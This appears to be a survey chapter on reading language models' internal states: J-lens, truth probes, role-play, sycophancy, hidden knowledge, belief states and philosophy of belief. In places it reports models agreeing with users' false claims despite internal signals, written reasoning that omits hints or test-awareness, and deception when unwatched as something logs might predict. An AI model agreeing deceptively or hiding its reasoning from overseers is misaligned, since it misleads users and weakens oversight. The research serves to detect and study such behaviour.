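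It improves on an older tool, the logit lens. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its final activation by a table of weights, U. The logit lens applies U to an earlier activation, skipping the remaining layers. This works poorly in early layers, because later layers may represent the same concept in a different direction.

To correct for this, the J-lens estimates how a small change in an activation affects the final activations at the same position and later ones:

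J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

scores = U × (J × h), with J × h rescaled before the multiplication

Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts keeps an activation's general tendency to produce a word and discards effects specific to one text.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the final scores for "nurse" and "physicist" are the first and second. If later layers usually swap the two numbers, J is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. For the activation (0, 2), the logit lens gives "physicist" a score of 2 and "nurse" a score of 0. Multiplying by J first gives (2, 0), so the J-lens correctly ranks "nurse" first.

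This can reveal intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" in one group of layers and "seven" in later ones. The tuned lens, another variant of the logit lens, tends to skip such steps because it learns to predict the model's final output. An NLA might describe these steps, but it normally reads one layer and writes hundreds of tokens per activation, whereas the J-lens needs only a fixed calculation at each layer.

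Experiments also link the words to the model's behaviour. When Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen a sport and was about to name it, "Soccer" was high on the list. Replacing the J-lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby made the model answer "Rugby". To test whether other parts of the activation worked equally well, the researchers split vectors for whole concepts into a part made up of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so only 5% of the time.

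In safety tests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that did not appear in the model's output. Deleting these representations sometimes led to new harmful behaviour, which is stronger evidence that they affect what the model does than the J-lens readings alone.

However, the model can use a concept that isn't on the list. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a story set in the past, it chose a suitable past-tense word although "past" never appeared in the J-lens. "Past" did appear when the researchers asked when the story took place. The J-lens seems to show what the model is ready to put into words, which is a small part of what it represents. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens lists are mostly noise.

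The basic J-lens also covers only single-token concepts, and it doesn't show how they relate to each other. For example, "fake" might refer to the whole test, to one email in it or to something the user claimed. The J-lens can therefore support part of an NLA's description by showing that a concept is active and affects the output, but it can't confirm the sentence in which the NLA uses that concept.

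## When a model's statements and its internal representations disagree

Suppose a user asks a model whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and it answers "Yes". The model's stated belief, meaning what it says when asked, is that Sydney is the capital, but a truth probe might score "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false. The model may be lying, but there are more ordinary explanations. It may be playing a character who believes Sydney is the capital, or going along with a user who said so first. The wording of the question may favour "Yes", or the model may answer "Yes" to nearly everything because its threshold for doing so is too low. The probe may also be measuring something other than truth, such as how likely the sentence is to appear in text.

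### Models playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B speak as people from the past. The personas were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin's first set included "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", a mainstream view in 1882. Comparing the two sets shows whether a persona affects the character's own false beliefs more than other falsehoods.

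The researchers created the personas in four ways. They wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that described the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. They also put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life in the prompt without naming the person. In a third method, they fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character. The fourth and most thorough method, Open Character Training, uses a short description of the character's voice and worldview to train the model to prefer answers that fit it, then trains the model on self-descriptions written as the character.

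To measure what the models represented as true, they trained linear truth probes on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements and applied them to the activation at the end of each new statement. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so they trained new probes for the fine-tuned models.

They also tested the models' behaviour. They made a model assert one of the character's false beliefs, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the false belief. The table gives results for Llama, along with a version that had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful medical advice:

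| Fine-tuning | Rise in probe score | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the probe score is for claims that deny or praise historical atrocities, while the other figures cover 13 kinds of statement, including ordinary facts.

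With the system prompt, Llama answered every question about its identity in character, but its representation of truth changed little. It defended the character's false beliefs even less often than after fine-tuning on 300 answers. Simple training on a character's answers also had little effect, so the difference isn't between prompting and training. Models trained this way often withdrew a false claim while continuing to speak as Darwin. They weren't just giving in to any challenge, because 65% of the time they defended true statements that the character would have accepted. Open Character Training had a larger effect, making Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

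Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. Two of their results reduce this worry. Before any role-play, the probe gave similar scores to both sets of false statements, so it wasn't simply scoring ideas higher because they had once been popular. The direction that best separated the two sets was almost perpendicular to the truth direction.

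In a third result, questions and answers about a character's life lowered Llama's probe scores for all kinds of statement, but lowered them less for the character's false beliefs than for other falsehoods. The difference was 0.88 on the probe's unscaled output, compared with 0.67 when the questions were about other people's lives and about 0.33 when they were about neutral facts. Most of the effect in Llama therefore didn't depend on the particular character. Small shifts in a probe's score are weak evidence that a model has adopted someone's beliefs. The study provides better evidence that a model can play a part convincingly while its probe scores hardly change.

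### Conversations that reverse the readings

Longer conversations can have a much larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B scripted conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Afterwards, a truth probe scored false answers about chakras above true ones but still ranked answers about basic science correctly. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect.

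Lampinen and colleagues had found that a simpler probe was unreliable. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, the probe's readings reversed too, so it may have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data for their main probes, but the conversations about chakras and consciousness still reversed those probes' readings. They attribute the changes to role-play rather than to a change in what the model believes.

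The two studies used different models. Lampinen and colleagues read activations from the model's own "Yes" or "No", while Sturgeon and colleagues mainly read them from statements in the user's turn. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results from the model's turn, so the long conversations may matter more than where the activations are read. A probe that works on isolated statements can evidently fail on the subject of a conversation.

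### What a character believes and what is so

A model could also represent the aether as something Darwin believed in, without treating it as real. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looks for this distinction. In one of its stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. If she doesn't see it, she still believes the false statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk."

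They trained separate linear probes for Noor's view and for the facts, using the outputs of attention heads in Mistral-7B. Many heads encoded the facts. Probes detected nothing about Noor's view in most heads, but they were over 80% accurate on some heads in the middle layers. Pushing activations towards "true for the character, false in fact" raised the model's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters from 33% to 66%, but its accuracy on characters who were right fell from 95% to 85%.

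*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model looks up what each of two characters believes, and how it updates one character's beliefs when that character can see what the other does. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) suggests that part of this mechanism isn't specific to beliefs. It compares how Qwen2.5-14B handles three kinds of problem, in which a character misses a change, a photograph shows how things looked before a change, or a Python program copies a list before changing the original.

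The researchers copied the outputs of attention heads between prompts. Heads in the middle layers signalled whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and later heads retrieved the old or the current value. Mostly the same heads mattered in all three kinds of problem. Vectors taken from the photograph problems changed answers about beliefs slightly more than vectors taken from the belief problems did. Transfer to the code problems was weaker, with transferred vectors having 36% of the effect of vectors taken from the code problems themselves.

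A probe for "Noor is mistaken" may therefore be detecting that some record is out of date. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional mechanisms for beliefs, and their stories used only three templates with two possible answers each. Researchers decoding a model's beliefs should label whether each character believes a statement separately from whether it is true. Otherwise they could mistake Noor's belief for the model's.

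### Agreeing with the user

A user's opinion can have the same effect as a persona. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models often detect a user's mistake before agreeing with it. Across twelve models, many of the attention heads that responded most to false statements also responded most to users' false opinions. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements barely changed. The heads evidently help the model avoid agreeing with false opinions. But to show that a model detected a particular mistake, researchers would need to find a signal of that detection in the conversation where the model agreed.

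Agreement may also have little to do with pleasing the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often move towards a claim no matter who is said to have made it, and that they more often side with a source that seems reliable when it contradicts the user. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier work that treats a model as sycophantic, or telling users what they want to hear, whenever it changes its answer after a user objects. But a model that was unsure of its first answer could have a better reason to change it.

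### Hidden knowledge or a bad threshold

A model's answers can be much less accurate than a probe's even when the prompt contains no persona or opinion. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one edit that made it invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was 50% accurate. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 and was 89.8% accurate.

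This looks like hidden knowledge, but most of it was already in the model's output. From the model's scores for the next token, Villuri and colleagues calculated

margin = (score for "YES") − (score for "NO")

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above 0. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.4. The model answers "YES" to both, although it favours "YES" more strongly for the valid one. Raising the threshold to 2.93, about the value the researchers fitted, gives the right answer in both cases.

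The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887. The researchers fitted the threshold on 29 types of argument and tested it on a thirtieth, repeating this for every type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, which closed about 78% of the gap between the model's answers and the probe's. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, mainly by shifting the margins so that about half fell below 0.

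The remaining difference in AUROC between the probe and the margin shrank from 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. On the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the probe was right 63% of the time.

Some failures came from the answer format. The largest model was 84.8% accurate when it could write freely, partly because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Applying a fitted threshold to its margins raised accuracy to 94.2%. When the researchers asked for "A" or "B" instead, the 4-billion-parameter model's margins ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement of the options, an error that no change of threshold can fix.

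The probe evidently used the plausibility of the conclusion as well as its logical relation to the premises. It still had an AUROC of 0.817 without the premises, so the conclusion alone was often enough to distinguish valid from invalid cases. When the invalid conclusions only swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

The remainder may be larger for other tasks. When the smallest model had to work out where an ant ended up after two or three moves on a grid, the AUROC was 0.704 for the probe and 0.587 for the margin. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, so there was little knowledge to find. Villuri and colleagues also cite Gekhman and others, who found a 40% relative gap between internal and output-based scores on factual questions. The result from Villuri and colleagues covers artificial yes/no problems and models of up to 8 billion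 parameters, but it still shows that a probe should outperform the model's margin, and not just its answers, before anyone credits the model with hidden knowledge.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text doesn't always show when they have settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the text with the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, a probe could predict the final answer well before another model could infer it from the text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe gave its final answer over 90% probability from the start. Interrupting the models and asking for an answer also revealed their choice early, so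 a probe wasn't the only way to detect it.

On difficult science questions, the rise in the probe's accuracy more closely matched what the text revealed, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Written changes of mind were also about twice as common in responses where the probe wasn't confident throughout as in those where it was. The text is therefore more informative when the model can't reach an answer without it.

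However, a probe can be wrong about when a model has decided on its answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) probed Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before the model wrote the name of a wrong candidate. The probes identified the name it was about to write 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1%, close to chance. In Qwen3-8B, with different questions and a probe that read all the reasoning so far, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate. Boppana and colleagues' probe also read all the reasoning so far, so this problem may affect their results less.

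Written reasoning can also omit what caused an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which models usually followed a hint in the prompt but almost never mentioned it. Other models wrote down a mistaken step and then continued as if they had corrected it. Descriptions of Claude's activations have also referred to it being tested when its written reasoning didn't. A sentence like "the user says it's Sydney, so I'll agree" is useful evidence, but its absence shows very little.

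### Checking one answer

To find out why the model said that Sydney is the capital of Australia, we can start with checks that don't require access to its activations:

1. **Remove the context.** Ask again in a new conversation, without any persona or opinion from the user. If the answer changes to "No", put the persona and the opinion back one at a time to see which one matters. If it's the opinion, attribute the claim to an encyclopedia instead. A model that still agrees may be treating the claim as evidence rather than trying to please the user.
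2. **Change the question.** Ask whether Canberra is the capital, then ask for the capital's name. If the model says "Yes" to both cities but names Canberra, the yes/no format is probably at fault.
3. **Adjust the threshold.** Ask a few hundred similar questions, half of which should get a "Yes", and find the margin that best separates the two halves. If that margin is 2 and the Sydney question has a margin of 1.5, the model's own output favours "No". It then agrees with the probe.
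4. **Test the probe.** Try it on "Canberra is the capital of Australia", "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" and common mistakes about other countries. It may just give low scores to sentences about Sydney. If the original answer came from a long conversation, test the probe on statements about the same subject within that conversation.
5. **Change the activation.** Move it along the probe's direction and ask again about the capital, then about where Australia's parliament meets. If both answers change as predicted, the model probably uses the information that the probe detects.

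More than one explanation may apply: a model might lean slightly towards "Yes" in general and also give that answer only when the user suggests it. If the model still favours "Yes" after the third check, and the probe passes the last two, the model probably has information that its answer doesn't reflect. To call the answer a lie, we would also need evidence that the model was trying to mislead the user.

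## When a decoded signal counts as a belief

A probe that passes every check on the Sydney question shows that the model has information its answer doesn't reflect. Whether this information amounts to a belief depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have given three main answers.

### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that to believe Canberra is the capital of Australia, a system needs an internal state that represents this and plays the right causal role. The state might, for instance, help to produce an answer about where the parliament meets. Dispositionalists think believing it means being disposed to behave as if it were true. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour.

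Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply representationalism and interpretationism to language models and find that instability is potentially the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, so there may be no single set of beliefs that explains its behaviour. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that all the answers might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case some of them are lies. Instability is also a problem for representationalists, because an internal state that guides behaviour in one prompt but not in another may not have the causal role of a belief. But representationalists can at least examine the state directly, since researchers have complete access to a network's activations.

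*Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) gives another reason to look inside a model. When a child passes a psychological test, we assume the child is thinking much as an adult would, partly because we know their brains are similar. We have no such knowledge about language models. Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof, was responding to its handler's unintentional cues. A model's correct answers could also come from a process very different from the one we assume.

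### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument

Looking inside a network could also reveal that it has no beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that our everyday idea of belief assumes propositional modularity, their term for the view that beliefs are separable states that have particular contents and cause other beliefs and behaviour.

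They illustrate this with Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we normally assume that there is a fact about which one did.

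Many older models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node with links to the concepts it contains, so deleting a node removes only that memory. Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with a neural network trained on a handful of propositions. Much of that network contributes to every answer, and no part stands for any one proposition, so they thought it made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused an answer. They took no position on whether human memory works like this, but concluded that if it does, beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston doesn't.

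Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that a representation can have effects even if it is spread over many units. Something that is separable at one level of description doesn't have to be separable at a lower level. For example, the gene for sickle cell anaemia has a distinct role in genetics, although its chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Egan also cites a simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is distributed. People don't lose beliefs strictly one at a time either. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something.

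Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a similar position for language models, using the philosopher Martin Davies's idea of tacit knowledge. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and all the cats have both pointy ears and slitted pupils. Its behaviour fits a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. It has tacit knowledge of the rule about ears only if something inside it that corresponds to that rule causes its answers. Davies thought neural networks couldn't meet his conditions for tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that transformers can, citing as preliminary evidence edits that change where a model says the Eiffel Tower is.

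Those edits often leave related answers unchanged, so separability seems to be a matter of degree. Clouseau's case suggests an experiment that can be run on a language model but not on a person. An experimenter could give the model both facts, remove the information about the hotel from its activations, and check whether it still concludes that the butler is lying. The experimenter could then restore that information and remove the information about the train. If only the second removal changes the conclusion, the model was relying on the fact about the train. If neither does, the model may have used both facts, or it may have switched to whichever one remained.

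### Four standards

People's bets can show how strongly they believe something, but this test doesn't suit a language model, which can't collect winnings and may not want them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose looking for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

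The first criterion is accuracy. Decoded beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why it performs well. Researchers can test this by comparing the decoded verdicts with settled facts. If the method decodes credences, they can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the credence and 1 for a true statement, or 0 for a false one. Lower is better, so a credence of 0.9 in a true statement scores 0.01, while 0.6 scores 0.16. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on false texts might reasonably believe falsehoods, but they rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test.

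Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be consistent with one another and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. A probe should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work on combinations of statements, and the credence in "A and B" should never exceed the credence in A. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

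To test for uniformity, researchers develop a decoding method on one subject and apply it unchanged to others. If truth lies at one end of a direction for cities and at the other end for numbers, the method has failed. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard because we most want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where we can't check the answers. A model that fails the test might still track the truth, but in different ways for different subjects. Better methods could also reveal a uniformity that current ones miss, for example by reading later layers for more complicated sentences.

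Finally, the model must use the representation as a belief. Suppose it is raining and a user can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should become more likely to recommend the newspaper. A general test is difficult because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. Two models with the same belief might give opposite answers if one's goal is to inform the user and the other's is to deceive them.

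Marks and Tegmark's truth probes for Llama-2-13B do fairly well by these standards:

| Standard | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 95% on Spanish vocabulary | Met for short factual statements |
| Coherence | Handles negation better after training on statements and their opposites | Partly met |
| Uniformity | Transfers from numbers to Spanish, but the direction can differ between statements about cities and their negations | Partly met |
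| Use | Moving activations along the direction changes which statements the model labels true | Met for labelling |

The verdict on coherence is only partial because these probes give scores rather than credences, and researchers must convert the scores before they can check whether they obey the laws of probability. The evidence that models use what the probes decode is also narrow, since a model that believed "carne" meant "fish" would mistranslate a menu as well as mislabel a sentence. Researchers have therefore found something belief-like for simple facts, but it is too early to use these probes to determine a model's beliefs in general.

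### The possibility of error

Harding, whose account Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, sets three conditions for a model's activations to represent a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't meet the third condition, because we wouldn't call the smoke mistaken if it came from something else.

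Herrmann and Levinstein consider the third condition redundant for beliefs, because anything that can mark a sentence as true can also mark a false one as true. Chalmers thinks a good theory of content must satisfy this condition, but that the condition doesn't determine what a state represents.

However, when a truth probe scores a false statement as true, the condition can help show whether the probe or the model is wrong. The mistake is probably the model's if the model reasons from the falsehood in other tasks, and probably the probe's if the model consistently reasons from the truth.

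### Whether decoded beliefs guide answers

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model uses the decoded signal during its written reasoning. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?", often adding a false claim, such as that the capital was New York. They measured how strongly each answer was present in the activations while the model reasoned.

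To do this, they used Patchscopes to make the model describe its own activations, and checked whether each description mentioned Paris or New York. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of activations from which it can be decoded. If Paris appeared for 60% of them and New York for 15%, the difference would be 0.45. This happens to be the median for Gemma-3-27B when the prompt contained no false claim. Positive numbers in the table favour the true answer:

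| What the prompt adds | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, without a source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

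The neutral mention had a much smaller effect than the false claim, so the measure responds to more than the presence of the words "New York". A reliable source also made the false answer more dominant than an unreliable one did, though the difference was small in Llama.

The difference in dominance predicted which answer the models would give. To test whether it also influenced the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an activation that encoded only the answer the model hadn't chosen and added it repeatedly during the reasoning. Across factual questions and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, this shifted the two answers' scores in the intended direction 66.7–85.4% of the time in these two models, compared with 50% by chance. A shift counted even if the final answer stayed the same, but the intervention could also reverse the answer when the written reasoning was held fixed. Random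 noise and unrelated representations had no similar effect.

These results are good evidence that the decoded representations guide the model's answers, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that guides the output, which doesn't require the model to take anything to be true. A model could represent the concept "Paris" strongly while rejecting the claim that Paris is the capital of France. Adding a representation of New York may make the model more likely to write "New York" without changing its view about France. A stronger test would be to ask the model a question whose answer depends on which city it takes to be the capital, such as which city to visit to see the French parliament.

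### More than one possible log

Belief and desire depend on each other, which makes both difficult to identify. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true, and desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. We can therefore change the beliefs we attribute and still explain the same behavior by changing the desires too.

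A model that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia may believe this and want to inform the user, or it may believe that the capital is Canberra and want to please the user. Asking the model again without the user's opinion would help to distinguish these interpretations. Quine and Davidson argue that some incompatible interpretations could fit the results of every such test, and *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies their argument to thought logging.

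Herrmann and Levinstein's standards reduce this freedom. Accuracy plays the role of Davidson's principle of charity, under which an interpreter starts by assuming that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true. Uniformity rules out switching decoding methods whenever one gives an awkward result. But two probes could meet all four standards equally well and still give different results for unusual statements.

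How much this objection matters depends on what the competing logs predict. If one log implies that the model will deceive users when nobody is watching and the other implies that it won't, an experiment could decide between them. If both give the same predictions about what the model would do in every situation and after every intervention, an auditor could use either. The objection therefore weakens the claim that a log reveals the model's one true set of beliefs more than it weakens the case for using logs to predict behavior.

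### What a log of propositions hides

Even a correct log could leave out differences between models that matter for prediction. Suppose two models agree that Greg is a nurse or a lawyer. The first has stored this sentence as a separate item, while the second has stored only that Greg is a nurse and infers the longer claim when asked. The log would list the same belief for both. But if researchers changed Greg's job to "physicist" in both models, the second would stop agreeing that he was a nurse or a lawyer, while the first might still agree.

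The objection is strongest against a log that counts everything a model could work out as something it already believes. Logging only active judgements partly avoids the objection, because the second model would form the judgement about nurses and lawyers only when needed. Recording the mechanism behind each entry, an extension Chalmers proposes, would also distinguish the two models. This would make the log more useful for prediction, but partly because the log would have become a description of the network's algorithm.

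Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict behaviour better than propositional ones. He defends propositional explanations as a supplement because people can understand them, they give the system's reasons, and they capture patterns that a detailed account of the computation may miss. For example, two chess programs with different code may both move a queen because they aim to win and judge that the move will achieve this. A list of their calculations wouldn't make this similarity obvious.

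### Attitudes without minds

Another objection is that language models can't have beliefs, perhaps because they lack consciousness or understanding. Chalmers avoids this dispute by introducing generalised propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, and we can use this to predict that it will turn on the heating. Whether AI systems also have beliefs in the full mental sense is a separate question. He thinks some disputes about it are verbal, because "belief" can mean several things.

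The generalised notion also helps with the worry that "belief" and "desire" are crude categories from everyday psychology. Researchers can replace them with more precise categories, as long as these still include something like goals and models of the world. A system also does not need to contain sentences to have attitudes. A mouse may represent its surroundings with something like a map, which can be accurate or inaccurate even if no part of it resembles a sentence.

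Chalmers answers the complaint that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs by noting that people also give many wrong answers. A wrong answer that stays the same however the question is worded suggests that the model has a false belief, while an answer that changes with the wording may mean the model is making different judgements at different times.

These replies make it easier to justify attributing attitudes to AI systems, but make the attribution less informative. If a thermostat has generalised attitudes, learning that a language model has them too tells us little about how it will behave. We would still need something like the four standards to tell whether a particular attitude is stable, fits with the others and affects a wide range of tasks.

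### Probabilities over hidden states

Propositions may be the wrong unit for describing a network's beliefs. A system that predicts a sequence may do best to keep a probability for each possible state of the process that generates it, and to update them all together. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 80% of the time. Before the first toss, the belief state is (0.5, 0.5). After a head, we multiply each probability by that coin's chance of landing heads and divide by the total:

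fair: 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.25 + 0.40) = 0.385

biased: 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.25 + 0.40) = 0.615

A second head would raise the biased coin to 0.719, while a tail would lower it to 0.390. If the person could also swap coins between tosses, the calculation would include the chance of a swap:

new P(j) = Σ_i P(i) × T_ij(x) / total

Here T_ij(x) is the probability that the process, starting in state i, produces symbol x and moves to state j. The total is the sum of the numerators for all states.

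Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these probabilities in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. One process that generated the sequences had three hidden states, so every belief state an ideal observer could reach can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Together, these points form a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's final activations reproduced the fractal closely. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences and refitted the map, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so fitting a map doesn't produce the fractal by itself.

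In another process, many of the 36 possible belief states gave identical predictions for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The distances between the transformer's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to find the close match with belief states. The transformer evidently kept information about later symbols beyond what it needed to predict the next one, although its training scored only next-symbol predictions.

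Belief states and propositions are compatible, because we can calculate credences in propositions from a belief state. With the two coins, 0.615 is the credence in "the coin is biased". With eight hidden states, eight probabilities determine the credence in each of the 256 claims that the true state belongs to a particular set, such as "state 1 or state 4". A log that listed the credence in each claim separately would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the credences change together. The eight probabilities better describe what the network keeps track of, and propositions are convenient for reporting the parts that interest us.

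We may not have words for the states we want to report. Chalmers allows for contents that no sentence in our language expresses, and suggests that a log of these states might need new notation for them.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tested whether transformers also keep belief states when they learn from something closer to ordinary language. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its word choice. Each state added a different, unrelated feature direction to Gemma's activations. The states formed a ring. At each token, the variable had a 95% chance of keeping its state and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone.

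For comparison, Jerpelea calculated the belief state of an ideal observer who knew the rules of the ring and exactly how each state affected Gemma's word choices. The observer's best guess about the current state was right 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the new transformer's best layer was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The probe explained 49% of the variation in the observer's probabilities.

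Much of this success came from recognizing the current state by its effect on the words. In a second version of the text, the variable had the same eight states but could jump from any state to any other. A transformer trained on this version still explained 41% of the variation when tested on text from the ring. The first transformer's extra eight percentage points are better evidence that it had learned how the states follow one another. As expected, this advantage disappeared before the first change of state in each document, where knowing the ring does not help.

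The first transformer's representations of the states also reflected the ring. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each state, using only text from before the first change so that traces of neighbouring states couldn't create the pattern. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, the true one fitted these averages best. The true arrangement didn't stand out in the transformer trained on random jumps, or in one trained on text without the hidden variable.

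Jerpelea ran no interventions, so these results don't show that the transformer uses the probabilities to predict words. It may not, since Emneby and colleagues' least-squares probe decoded such probabilities accurately but barely steered the model.

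## What connects a model's vectors to things in the world

When we decode an entry such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru), we assume that one vector is about a man and another is about a country. But a model trained on text has only encountered the words "Greg" and "Peru". Its vector for "Peru" might represent facts about the word, such as that it often appears near "Lima". Whether the vector is about the word or the country affects what counts as a mistake. If most of the training texts put Machu Picchu in Chile, a model that did the same would accurately reflect what people write, even though the geography is wrong. We could call this a false belief about Peru only if the vector is about the country.

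### From symbols to vectors

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem for programs that manipulate symbols by rules. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more unknown words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Someone who already reads Chinese can interpret the dictionary, but then the meaning comes from the reader. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how symbols could have meaning without such an interpreter.

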